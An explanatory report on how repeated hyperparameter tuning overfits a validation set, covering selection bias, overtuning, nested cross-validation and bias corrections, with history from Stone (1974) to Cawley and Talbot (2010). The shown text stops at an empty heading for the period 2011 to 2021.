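# Overfitting a validation set through repeated tuning, and the missing rule for when to stop

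## How tuning uses up a validation set

Developers of machine-learning models usually train many versions, score each on a validation set of examples not used in training, and keep the version with the highest score. Each score depends partly on the model's quality and partly on which examples happen to be in the validation set. This element of chance matters little when a developer compares a handful of versions, but over hundreds or thousands of comparisons it increasingly determines which version scores highest. That version then does less well on new data than its score led the developer to expect. Statisticians have understood this effect, called overfitting the validation set, for decades, yet developers seldom decide in advance how many comparisons they will make or what result would end the search.

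### Three sets of data and a loop

Developers commonly divide their data into three parts. The learning algorithm fits the model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, to the *training set*. Developers compare versions of the model on the *validation set*. Once every choice is final, they use the *test set* a single time to estimate the model's true performance, meaning how well it would do on average on new data from the same source. The validation and test sets are both *holdout sets*, meaning data kept out of training.

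Some settings, called *hyperparameters*, must be chosen before training starts. Examples are a network's learning rate and the number of trees in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). The training data alone cannot settle all of these choices. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new example by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. The number of neighbours that vote is a hyperparameter. With one neighbour, the method makes no errors on its own training set, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour, but it usually makes errors on new examples. A developer who relied on training error would always pick one neighbour, so hyperparameter choices have to be compared on examples that the models have not seen. One complete choice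 of hyperparameters, or of training code, is a *configuration*.

When data are scarce, a single validation set may be too small to be very useful, so developers turn to cross-validation. In the five-fold version, the developer splits the data into five equal parts, or folds, and trains five models, leaving out a different fold each time. The developer then scores each model on the fold left out of its training and averages the scores. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, point out that people use this procedure both to choose a model and to estimate how good the chosen model is, and that one round cannot do both. Once a developer has picked a configuration by its cross-validation score, the folds used to compute that score have in effect become training data.

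Nested cross-validation separates choosing a configuration from estimating performance. Within each outer training portion, the developer runs a complete inner cross-validation to choose a configuration, then scores the result on the outer fold. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a formula by which a search over 20 configurations with five outer and five inner folds takes 505 training runs, against 100 for plain five-fold cross-validation. The extra runs provide an estimate of how well the whole tuning procedure performs on data it did not use, but they do not stop the inner search from choosing a configuration that scored well by chance.

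To tune a model, the developer trains it with one configuration, scores it on the validation set, adjusts the configuration based on the score, and repeats. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, warns researchers never to run this loop on the test set, because the test set would become an implicit part of training. Seldin describes a developer who tunes a nearest-neighbour model, scores it on the test set, dislikes the result, tunes a neural network instead, and keeps the network because its test error is lower. The developer has now used the test set to choose a model, so the network's score on it is no longer an unbiased estimate, even though the set is still called a test set.

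### Ending a run and ending a search

A neural network learns in repeated passes over the training set. The developer can score it on the validation set after each pass and stop training when the score starts to fall, which Lones explains is a sign that the model is beginning to overfit the training data. This is called *early stopping*, and it ends only one training run with one configuration. This report is about when to end the search, which means no longer trying new configurations at all.

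Early stopping has a visible signal, because the validation score of a single model can rise and then fall during training. A search has no such signal, because it replaces its *incumbent*, the configuration with the best validation score so far, only when another configuration scores higher. The best score therefore never falls, and a plot of it against the number of trials looks like steady or slowing progress whether the gains are real or due to luck.

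Early stopping also uses the validation set, since it picks the best-scoring of many points in a run. Baygin and colleagues therefore class any data that guide early stopping as development data, whatever the developer calls them. A search over 100 configurations with 50 scored passes each evaluates the same examples 5,000 times. Scores from neighbouring passes of one run differ little, though, so the search has fewer than 5,000 separate chances of a lucky score.

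### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 examples and every model in a collection is truly 80% accurate. A model's score is the share of the examples it gets right, and it varies like the share of heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The score's standard error, its typical distance from the true accuracy, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the same formula to calculate how many examples a given precision requires. In the worst case, where a model is right half the time, a standard error of one point requires 2,500 examples, and 95% confidence of being within one point requires 10,000.

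Each of the 80% models scores 80% on average, and about one in forty scores 82.5% or higher by luck. If the developer scores *k* of them and keeps the best, and their errors are independent, the best model's expected score is the mean plus the standard error times the expected value of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Models compared (*k*) | Expected largest draw, in standard errors | Expected excess, in points | Expected best score | Excess by the √(2 ln *k*) formula |
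|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 | 81.9% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 | 83.2% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 | 84.1% | 4.7 |

Each model's validation error is an unbiased estimate of its true error, but the validation error of the chosen model is biased because the same data were used to choose it. Seldin calls this one of the hardest points about validation to grasp.

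The formula in the last column follows from a bound on the tail of the normal distribution. The chance that a standard normal draw exceeds *t* is at most e^(−t²/2), so among *k* draws the expected number above *t* is at most *k* e^(−t²/2). This bound falls to one when *t* = √(2 ln *k*), and draws much above that value are rare. Multiplying √(2 ln *k*) by the standard error gives an upper bound on the expected excess, which is too high at small *k* and slowly becomes accurate as *k* grows. The excess grows slowly but never levels off. Going from 10 models to 100 adds about 1.2 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.9. Changing the size of the validation set has a stronger effect, since a set four times as large halves every figure in the excess columns.

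The effect is severe on a small validation set. If 50 models are all truly 86% accurate and each is scored on 200 examples, the standard error of each score is about 2.5 points. If the models' errors are independent, the expected best score is a little over 91%.

Real models follow the same curve when they differ only by luck. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) trained random forests on 1,965 datasets, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Roth then compared the best AUC with the average, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The best of 5 seeds beat the average by 0.012, the best of 10 by 0.016, the best of 25 by 0.021, the best of 50 by 0.024 and the best of 100 by 0.026. Roth fits a logarithm to these five figures, but the normal calculation fits them equally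 well, since dividing each figure by the expected largest of that many standard normal draws always gives between 0.0103 and 0.0107. For logistic regression, which produces the same model from any seed, the best score was no higher than the average.

The assumption of independent errors is the most pessimistic of these. Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same examples, which shrinks the excess. *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports an excess of only 0.27 accuracy points in 60-second automated searches, about a fifth of what the formula predicts.

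### Choosing from a list and adaptive reuse

The table assumes that the developer wrote down all *k* configurations before seeing any score, as in a grid search, which tries every combination of a few preset values. The list has a known length, which limits how much luck can inflate the best score.

Most tuning by hand, and much automated tuning, involves *adaptive reuse*, which means choosing the next configuration based on earlier results on the same data. For example, a developer who sees that a learning rate of 0.003 beat 0.001 might try 0.004 next. If 0.003 won because it happened to suit a few odd validation examples, similar learning rates are likely to suit them too, so the search moves into a region selected by chance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) treats adaptive reuse as normal in data analysis and includes tuning parameters on earlier results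 among its examples.

Dive into Deep Learning distinguishes two problems with reusing a test set. The first is false discovery: if a developer tests 20 classifiers on the same test set, at least one of the scores may be misleading. The second arises when the developer designs a new classifier after seeing an earlier one's score, because the usual error estimate requires a model chosen without any contact with the test data.

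Choosing each configuration in response to earlier results can greatly increase the number of configurations that a guarantee about the final score has to cover. Suppose a developer starts from an existing model, learns after each trial only whether the new configuration beat the best so far, and has one follow-up in mind for either answer. The developer trains only 20 models in 20 trials, but just over a million different configurations (2²⁰ − 1) could have been tried, depending on the answers. Those answers depend partly on chance features of the validation set, so the guarantee has to cover all of the possible configurations. For normal errors, the √(2 ln *k*) formula gives a ceiling on the expected excess, even when the errors are not independent. In the 80% example, that ceiling is 3.1 points for 20 configurations listed in advance and 6.7 points for the million. A developer who sees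 exact scores, and can react differently to each, has even more possible paths. Ordinary tuning may stay far below these ceilings.

### Inflated scores, worse choices, changed rankings

Repeated tuning can do three kinds of damage, and evidence of one is easily taken for evidence of another.

In the 80% example, the only damage is an inflated score. All 100 models are equally good, so the developer loses nothing by keeping the luckiest one, but expects 83.2% from a model whose true performance is 80%. This difference between the chosen configuration's validation score and its true performance is the *validation gap*, and a fresh test set would expose it.

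In practice, a winning configuration's lead is part luck and part merit. Roth tried to separate the two on 2,047 datasets by drawing configurations from a pool of 19 and keeping the one with the best test score. With 10 configurations, the winner's AUC was 0.040 higher than that of a configuration chosen at random and scored by ordinary cross-validation. Using the seed experiments to measure pure luck, Roth attributes 88% of the lead to luck on samples of 2,000 rows but only 10% on samples of 10,000, where the rest reflects real differences between the models. The drop in luck's share is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the same comparison gave −0.021 with a single configuration, when it should have given roughly zero without any selection.

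Tuning can lead to a worse final choice only if the candidates differ in true performance. Seldin compares the situation to picking an archer for a competition by one trial shot each: with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and be chosen over a good one. If one model has a true accuracy of 82% and 99 others have 80%, again with 1,000 validation examples and independent errors, the better model gets the top score only about one time in five. That is still better than a random pick, which would find it one time in a hundred. In other circumstances, a longer search can leave the developer with a worse model than a shorter one would have. *Overtuning* means ending with a configuration whose true performance is below that of an earlier incumbent. A large validation gap does not establish that this has happened, because if luck had added three points to every candidate's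 score, the ranking would be unchanged and the developer would still choose the best model.

Uneven tuning can distort a ranking of methods, because the method with more configurations tried has more chances of a lucky score. Suppose method A yields models with 80% true accuracy and method B yields models with 81%. If the developer tries 1,000 configurations of A and 10 of B and reports the best validation score of each, A will score about 84.1% and B about 82.9%. Trying the same number of configurations of each would have inflated both scores but probably preserved the order.

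Zhang and Zhao found this kind of distortion in their own work. Their program ORCETRA does AutoML, the automatic selection and tuning of models, and in their first comparison it beat two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, by a wide margin. But ORCETRA had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result, while the other two tools used the test data only once. It also took a median of 120 seconds when the limit was 60. On the 143 datasets they reran with both faults corrected, ORCETRA's share of wins dropped from 59.4% to 34.3%, compared with 28.0% for FLAML and 27.3% for AutoGluon, and its differences from both tools were no longer statistically significant.

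The unequal running time accounts for most of that drop. In a comparison that changed only the selection rule, on 104 of the datasets, choosing on test data raised ORCETRA's win rate by 4.8 percentage points. A bias of 0.27 accuracy points had such a large effect because the contest was so close. In the original results, ORCETRA's median lead over its better rival on classification tasks was 0.10 points.

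### How this differs from ordinary data leakage

*Data leakage* usually means that test examples, or their labels, have entered training. Copies of the same record may appear in both the training and test sets, or the developer may have used the whole dataset to decide which input variables to keep. Baygin and colleagues demonstrate the effect of selecting variables this way with 10,000 variables of pure noise and 60 random labels. Selecting variables on all the data before cross-validation gives an apparent accuracy of 93.3%, but repeating the selection inside each training portion lowers it to 51.7%, about what coin-tossing would achieve. Sasse and colleagues cite a study that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans and was retracted because of a similar selection step.

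Repeated tuning leaks information from the validation set because the developer uses each score to decide what to try next. Inspecting the code would reveal no error, since every model trains on the training set alone. A score on 1,000 examples can take 1,001 values, so each trial reveals at most about ten bits of information, or at most one bit if the developer learns only whether the new model beat the current best. This can be called *optimisation leakage*, though the term is not established. Baygin and colleagues list "test-set erosion" among the types of data leakage, and Sasse and colleagues also count choosing a model by cross-validation and then reporting its score as leakage from test to training.

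A developer can eliminate ordinary leakage by splitting the data properly and fitting every step on the training portion, but can't eliminate optimisation leakage from a validation set, because the set exists to inform the developer's choices. In Roth's experiments, fitting scalers, encoders and similar preprocessing steps on the full data always raised AUC by less than 0.005, while choosing the best of 10 configurations on test data raised it by 0.040, a figure that includes real differences between the models. At extreme settings, however, copied rows inflated AUC by more than 0.07.

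### When to stop and what to commit to

A developer tuning a model must decide when to end the search and which configuration to use as the final model. A *stopping rule* is a condition, fixed before the search begins, for making the first decision, and a *commitment rule* is one for making the second. The decisions are separate, so a developer may stop after 200 trials and commit to the configuration from trial 40.

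Without a stopping rule, searches tend to end when someone likes the result. Lones advises against the urge to "fiddle around with hyperparameters until you find something that works", mainly because a systematic search finds better settings. Stopping this way is also statistically flawed, because a model can reach the target by chance. In the 80% example, roughly one model in a hundred scores 83% or more, so a developer who keeps going until a model reaches 83% will eventually get one, even though it is no better than the first. Published planning advice does not always include a stopping rule. Sasse and colleagues ask practitioners to fix the candidate models, search space, search strategy and evaluation scheme beforehand, but do not separately list when the search should end. Automated tools generally stop when they reach a tuning budget, which is a set number of trials or amount of time,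 as ORCETRA was meant to do after 60 seconds. The budget limits computation, but it does not depend on whether the validation set can still distinguish the candidates.

The usual rule is to choose the configuration with the highest validation score, but the validation data often give only weak evidence that it is better than the others. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports on groups of 50 medical-imaging models that differed in their random starting weights. On validation data, between 85% and 100% of the models in each group were statistically indistinguishable from the first one trained. Fewer were indistinguishable from the best model in their group (only 16.3% in one group of abdominal-scan models), but every group had some that were.

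After committing to a configuration, developers must also decide what to do with the validation data. Many retrain the chosen configuration on the training and validation sets together. Zhang and Zhao did this, and on the 104 datasets ORCETRA's share of wins rose from 32.7% to 40.4%. The retrained model learns from more examples, but the old validation score was measured on a different model, and Baygin and colleagues note that the new one can only be independently assessed on another untouched test set.

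## 1974 to 2010: choosing by held-out error and measuring the bias

Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, cites a 1931 study in which Larson randomly split an educational sample to see how much worse a regression fit data it had not used. Ten years later Horst, who was trying to predict success in marriage, found that the size of this drop depended strongly on how the predictor was built. Such studies used held-out data mainly to assess a predictor. Stone also used held-out data to choose the predictor, and treated assessing that choice as a separate task.

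### Choice and assessment

Stone starts from a family of predictors indexed by a quantity α, which plays the part of a hyperparameter. In one example the data fall into groups, and α sets how far each group's prediction moves from the group's own average towards the overall average. To score a value of α, Stone leaves out one of the *n* examples, fits the predictor to the rest, and records the loss *L* on the example left out. Averaging over all the examples gives

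C(α) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(yᵢ, ŷ(xᵢ; α, S₋ᵢ)),

where S₋ᵢ is the sample without example *i* and ŷ is the prediction. Stone calls picking the α with the lowest C(α) *cross-validatory choice*. For 14 baseball players with 45 battings each, the chosen α was 0.877, so each player's forecast lay most of the way towards the average of all 14.

The lowest C(α) is not a fair estimate of the chosen predictor's error, because every example had a say in choosing α. For *cross-validatory assessment*, Stone removes example *i* before making any choice, picks α afresh from the remaining *n* − 1 examples by leaving out each of them in turn, and only then predicts example *i*. Stone describes this as a "two-deep" analysis. With 40 examples, the choice takes 40 fits for each value of α, and the assessment takes 780 more, one for every pair of examples left out. This is nested cross-validation in its leave-one-out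 form. (Stone's term "double-cross" sounds as if it means the same thing, but it refers to choosing two parts of α in two stages.)

According to a later review, *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Allen and Geisser arrived at cross-validation independently at about the same time, and Stone was the first to distinguish clearly between choosing a model and assessing it. Stone avoided the word "validation" for assessment because it "has a ring of excessive confidence".

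Stone wanted the statistician to first choose a family of predictors that seemed reasonable for the problem and then minimise C(α) over the whole family, so the question of when to stop searching hardly arises. In one simulation the family had only eleven members, each a different weighting of the outer and inner values in a sample of seven. The candidates were so few and so closely related that luck could have little effect on the result. Cross-validatory choice did about as well as the best of three standard estimators on normal and heavy-tailed data, but not on uniform data.

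### Ng's case for passing over the top score

Ng (1997), in *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data*, considers a developer who must choose one model from a pool that might come from many runs of a randomised learning algorithm. Ng argues that when the pool is large and the validation data are noisy, a model with a higher validation error can be a better choice than the one with the lowest.

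An invented example shows how this can happen. A two-class task has 1,000 validation examples, 200 of them mislabeled. The pool contains 50 perfect models, which always give the true answer, and 100 imperfect ones, each of which errs on a random 1% of examples. Every perfect model scores exactly 80%, because it disagrees with all 200 wrong labels. An imperfect model averages 79.4%, but it gains whenever one of its mistakes matches a wrong label, and it has about a 1.4% chance of scoring above 80%. With 100 such models, at least one scores above 80% about three times in four, and a developer who picks the top scorer then gets an imperfect model. Picking the model ranked 15th out of 150 would almost always yield a perfect one.

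Ng's algorithm, LOOCVCV, applies leave-one-out cross-validation to choosing a model by validation score. As Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) describe it in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, LOOCVCV first estimates, for various values of *n*, the true error that results from keeping the model with the best validation score out of *n*. To do this, it holds back one validation example at a time, chooses the model that scores best on the others, and tests that model on the example held back. This requires no new training because the models are already trained. LOOCVCV then takes the *n* with the lowest estimated error as the number of models a developer can consider before considering more does harm.

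LOOCVCV then converts that *n* into a percentile of the validation ranking and keeps the model at that percentile. The best of *n* random draws lies, on average, a fraction 1/(*n* + 1) of the way down the full ranking. In the invented pool, the best *n* is nine, because fewer draws may miss the perfect models altogether and more draws are likelier to include an imperfect model that scored well by luck. Nine draws correspond to a point 10% of the way down the ranking, so LOOCVCV keeps the 15th of the 150 models.

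In this report's terms, the best *n* is an early form of stopping rule and the percentile is a commitment rule. Ng reports that in one domain LOOCVCV consistently beat keeping the model with the lowest validation error, even with reasonably large validation sets. According to Schneider and colleagues' summary, it did better than the usual choice on noisy synthetic data but was sometimes too cautious when there was less noise. For example, if all the labels in the invented pool were correct, no imperfect model could outscore a perfect one, so a rule that skipped the top-ranked model could only lower accuracy.

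LOOCVCV has two further limits as a stopping rule. It saves no computation, because the developer has to train the whole pool of models before finding out how many were worth considering. It also assumes that the models are random draws from one source, which is false under adaptive reuse, where each configuration depends on earlier scores.

### When a longer search makes the choice worse

A large pool does not always call for such caution. Suppose the candidates all come from one source, their true accuracies follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and each score adds independent normal noise with the same variance σ². The best estimate of a candidate's true accuracy, given its score *s*, is then

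μ + (*s* − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This estimate reduces every lead over the average by the same proportion, so it rises with *s*, and the top scorer is the best bet however many candidates there are.

If candidate models have a mean true accuracy of 80% with a standard deviation of one point, and each is scored on 1,000 validation examples, the best-scoring of 10 candidates scores 82.5% on average and has an average true accuracy of 81.0%. The best of 100 scores 84.0% with a true accuracy of 81.6%, and the best of 1,000 scores 85.2% with a true accuracy of 82.0%. The gap between validation and true accuracy grows from 1.5 points with 10 candidates to 3.2 with 1,000, but true accuracy also rises, so a developer who stopped this search because the gap was widening would miss a real improvement.

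The condition of equal noise matters because the model with the higher score can otherwise be the worse choice. In the same population, a model that scores 83% on 100 examples has an estimated true accuracy of about 80.2%, while one that scores 82% on 1,000 examples has an estimated true accuracy of 80.8%. Noise was also unequal in the invented pool, since the perfect models' scores did not vary once the labels were fixed.

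The condition that all candidates come from one source matters too, because many searches start from a default that other people have already refined. Suppose the default has a true accuracy of 80%, every rival the developer tries has a true accuracy of 78%, and the validation set has 500 examples. The default's score has a standard error of 1.79 points and a rival's has one of 1.85, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.58 points, which is larger than the two-point gap in true accuracy. If errors are independent and scores roughly normal, the odds are as follows.

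| Rivals tried | Chance that some rival outscores the default | Average true accuracy of the model kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 22% | 79.6% |
| 10 | 66% | 78.7% |
| 100 | 91% | 78.2% |

Meanwhile, the best score rises to an average of about 82.6% with 100 rivals, so the developer appears to gain more than two points over the default's true accuracy but actually loses nearly two. This is overtuning, which Schneider and colleagues found to be typically mild but occasionally severe in recorded searches.

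The developer could keep the default unless a rival beats it by some margin, but the right margin depends on how much the rivals' true accuracies vary. If they are spread around 78% with a standard deviation of one point, a rival would have to score about 86.9% before its estimated true accuracy reached the default's 80%. With a standard deviation of three points, a score of 80.8% would be enough. A developer rarely knows this spread before the search begins, and the spread of the scores overstates it because the scores include noise.

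### Tuning on data with nothing to find

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias on artificial data. They worked at the US National Cancer Institute, where researchers were trying to classify tumours from the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. For each experiment they generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each class, with 6,000 features per sample. In the main experiments the features had the same distribution in both classes, so any apparent skill was luck and no classifier could do better than 50% error on new data.

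Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier. The first, shrunken centroids, pulls each class's average profile towards the overall average by an amount that the user sets, then assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average. They chose that amount by ten-fold cross-validation. The second, a support vector machine, separates the classes with as wide a margin as possible. They chose its two hyperparameters from a grid by leave-one-out cross-validation, and reselected its three input features each time they left out a sample, so that the sample could not influence the selection. They then measured each tuned classifier's true error on 20,000 new samples.

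The lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine, although the true error of both was 50%. The estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low in 22.2% of the datasets for shrunken centroids and 25.3% for the support vector machine. In 18.5% of datasets, a researcher using shrunken centroids could have reported an error below 30% for a classifier that was guessing.

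Varma and Simon explain the bias with a short calculation. If *k* settings are equally good, and their error estimates are independent and each as likely to fall below the true error as above it, the chance that the lowest estimate is too low is 1 − (1/2)^*k*, or 99.9% for ten settings. Their simulations measure only how much scores are inflated, though, because every setting was equally useless.

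### Validation error that falls while test error rises

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, examined whether tuning can make the model itself worse. They drew artificial data from four overlapping clusters, two for each class, so they could calculate any model's true error from the known distribution. The best possible classifier would misclassify about 12.4% of these data.

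They used kernel ridge regression, which classifies a new example by its similarity to the training examples. Their version has a separate hyperparameter for each input variable, which controls how quickly similarity falls as examples differ in that variable, and another that limits the model's complexity. This classifier reached 12.5% error with 4,096 training examples and hyperparameters tuned on true error, so it was well suited to the problem.

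Cawley and Talbot then generated 1,000 datasets of only 64 examples each. On each dataset, an optimiser adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the squared error in four-fold cross-validation. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the 100 steps they plotted. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps, then slowly rose as the optimiser began to fit chance features of the 64 examples. The average rise was small, but it was substantial in one dataset that they plot separately, and they note that stopping the optimiser early would have produced a better model.

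This is direct evidence that a search can go on too long, even with only three hyperparameters. But a developer could not use it to decide when to stop, because they would have seen only the falling curve. Cawley and Talbot could see the turning point because they knew the distribution that generated the data. The figure of 30 to 40 steps is also specific to this optimiser, classifier and sample size.

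To get evidence from practical problems, they tuned two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version uses one similarity hyperparameter for all the input variables, and the flexible version uses one for each. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with ideal tuning the flexible version could never do worse. They tuned both versions by minimising the sum of squared leave-one-out errors. Four of the datasets show the pattern and an exception to it.

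| Dataset | Input variables | Selection score, simple | Selection score, flexible | Test error, simple | Test error, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 13 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| German credit | 20 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Waveform | 21 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Image | 18 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

On eight of the 13 datasets, the flexible version had the lower, and therefore better, selection score but the higher test error, though some of the differences were tiny. Its test error was lower by a statistically significant margin only on the image dataset. On the heart dataset, a developer who chose between the two versions by selection score would have picked the one that made six more errors per hundred patients. These results compare a small search space with a large one, rather than an early point in a search with a later one, so Schneider and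 colleagues regard Cawley and Talbot's evidence for overtuning on real data as limited.

Cawley and Talbot attribute the damage to random variation in the selection score, which shifts the location of its minimum from one sample to another, whereas a constant bias would not. When they chose hyperparameters with 100 different validation sets of 64 examples each, some of the models badly underfitted the training data and others badly overfitted it. With validation sets of 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered much more closely around the true optimum.

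They suggest remedies mostly borrowed from ordinary training, including penalising extreme hyperparameters, stopping early, tuning fewer hyperparameters, and averaging over several good settings instead of keeping only the best one. They found some support for averaging in an experiment with entirely separate training and test data, where the median of the hyperparameters chosen on five training sets gave lower test error than the hyperparameters chosen on each training set alone. However, the median drew on five times as much data, so the experiment does not show that averaging would help as much with a single dataset.

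### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Varma and Simon, like Cawley and Talbot, recommend treating tuning as part of training and repeating it every time data are held out for assessment. Nested cross-validation does this, for example with five outer folds for assessment and five inner folds for tuning.

1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into five inner folds, score every configuration by cross-validation on them, and pick the best.
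3. Train that configuration on all the data outside the outer fold.
4. Score the resulting model on the outer fold, which had no part in steps 2 and 3.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the five scores.

With *c* configurations, *J* inner folds and *K* outer folds, this takes *K*(*cJ* + 1) model fits. Each outer round may pick a different configuration, so the developer still has to tune once more on the full dataset and train the winner, which takes another *cJ* + 1 fits. In the earlier example of 20 configurations with five folds at each level, the assessment takes 505 fits and the final model another 101. Varma and Simon used 40 outer rounds, each leaving out a single sample, with ten inner folds. With 20 configurations, their assessment would have taken 8,040 fits.

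On the data with no signal, their nested estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, against a true error of 50%. They also tried the support vector machine on data in which ten of the 6,000 features differed between the classes, and the nested estimate was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. They attribute both overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40. The smaller sample may explain part of the second overestimate, but it cannot explain the first, because a classifier trained on pure noise is wrong half the time whatever the sample size. A more likely cause is that removing one sample from a balanced set leaves 19 samples of its class and 20 of the other, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class.

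Cawley and Talbot measured how much skipping the inner loop biases the error estimate. They tuned the simple version of their classifier once on all the data, then cross-validated it with those hyperparameters fixed. The error estimate was lower than the nested one on all 13 benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. Another common shortcut is to reuse hyperparameters tuned on the first few splits of each dataset. When they applied it only to kernel ridge regression, that method appeared significantly better than two competitors, although the three hardly differed under fully nested tuning.

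Nested cross-validation assesses a tuning procedure, meaning everything the developer does between receiving the data and handing over a model. It does not improve the configuration that the final round of tuning selects or determine when the search should end. A developer can use it to compare two stopping rules, for example by running the whole procedure once with 50 trials per round and once with 500, but if they then keep whichever does better, the outer folds become validation data too.

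The method also requires a procedure that can start afresh in every outer round. A program can do this, but a person tuning a model by hand remembers what they learned in earlier rounds. Cawley and Talbot describe studies in which researchers tune interactively on all the data as a "preliminary study" and only then divide the data for evaluation. Hyperparameters chosen that way depend on examples that later serve as the test set.

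### Whether nesting is worth the cost

In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) later tested whether practitioners need nested cross-validation if they only want to pick the best learning algorithm for a particular problem and don't need an unbiased estimate of its error. They could instead use "flat" cross-validation, which tunes each algorithm and then compares the algorithms by their best scores. Those scores are too high, but that does no harm to the comparison if they are too high by about the same amount for every algorithm.

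Wainer and Cawley compared flat and nested cross-validation using 12 algorithms on 115 two-class datasets. Six times per dataset, they used half the data to choose an algorithm and the other half to measure its accuracy. When they chose among the three strongest algorithms, the two methods picked the same one 71% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. With all 12 algorithms, the methods agreed 62% of the time, compared with 8% for random picks. On the 32 datasets with at least 2,000 examples, agreement rose to 80% with three algorithms and 71% with all 12.

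When the two disagreed, the difference in accuracy was small. Wainer and Cawley compared it with a "threshold of irrelevance", based on how far the nested estimate missed the accuracy measured on the other half of the data. On average, the difference was 0.4 percentage points below the threshold. This standard is lenient on small datasets, where nested estimates can miss by a lot, and a small but consistent loss could fall below it. But the average loss from always using random forests, without any selection, was 1.1 points above the threshold.

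The result holds only for certain kinds of search. None of the 12 algorithms had more than three hyperparameters, and Wainer and Cawley are less confident about comparisons between algorithms with very different numbers of them, such as the simple and flexible kernels of 2010. In their own rankings, for example, gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of small decision trees and had the most hyperparameters of the 12, came first by flat scores but third by nested scores. They therefore limit their advice to practitioners choosing a model, not researchers trying to show that one algorithm is better than another.

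Their argument fits what other fields have found about small searches. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict a chemical's activity from its structure, concludes that selection bias may be negligible when a developer compares only a few stable models. It also warns against treating agreement between two error estimates as proof that there is no selection bias. Leaving out more data in each round makes the models worse, which raises the estimated error and can happen to cancel the optimism from selection. In that study, the estimated error was too low with 40% of the data left out and too high with 80% left out, so some percentage in between would have looked unbiased.

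Nested scores also become optimistic if the developer uses them to choose between candidates. Picking the best of 12 nested scores introduces selection bias, so an unbiased estimate for the winner would need another untouched test set or a third layer of cross-validation.

### Cheaper corrections

Some statisticians have tried to remove the bias without repeating the search. Tibshirani and Tibshirani, in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009), estimate it from fold scores that the developer already has. Let *e*ₖ(θ) be the error of configuration θ on fold *k*, θ̂ the configuration with the lowest average error, and θ̂ₖ the one with the lowest error on fold *k* alone. The estimated bias over *K* folds is

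(1/*K*) Σₖ [*e*ₖ(θ̂) − *e*ₖ(θ̂ₖ)],

and the developer adds it to the winning error. If the overall winner averages 20% error, and the best configuration on each fold separately averages 18.4%, the correction is 1.6 points and the adjusted error is 21.6%.

The correction uses the gap within each fold to estimate the gap between the winning score and the true error, but a single fold is smaller than the whole dataset, so chance affects its gap more. If all the configurations are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the average correction with *K* folds is √*K* − 1 times the true bias. It is exactly right with four folds, 24% too large with five, and more than twice the right size with ten. Real differences between the configurations would change these figures.

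*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, 2017) proposes BBC-CV, a method that reruns only the selection step. The developer first builds a table with a row for each example and a column for each configuration, where each cell holds the prediction that the configuration made while that example was held out. A program then draws rows at random with replacement until it has as many as the original table, finds the configuration that does best on the drawn rows, and scores that configuration on the rows it did not draw, usually about 37% of the total. It repeats this many times and averages the scores.

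The method trains no new models and works with any measure of performance. Tsamardinos reports that it has less bias and variance than nested cross-validation or the correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani. A second version uses the same resampling to drop configurations early, which saves computation on individual candidates but provides no rule for when to stop proposing new ones. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster variant that resamples whole folds instead of examples, so ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples means resampling a table of ten rows instead of 1,000.

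These corrections adjust the selected configuration's estimated performance but don't change which configuration is selected. They also treat the list of configurations as fixed. In an adaptive search, a different sample of validation examples would have led the developer to try different configurations, and resampling cannot account for these because they have no stored predictions. Nested cross-validation can account for them when a program runs the search, because the program repeats the search in every outer round and may try different configurations each time.

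## 2011 to 2021: automated tuning and why the end of the search was left open

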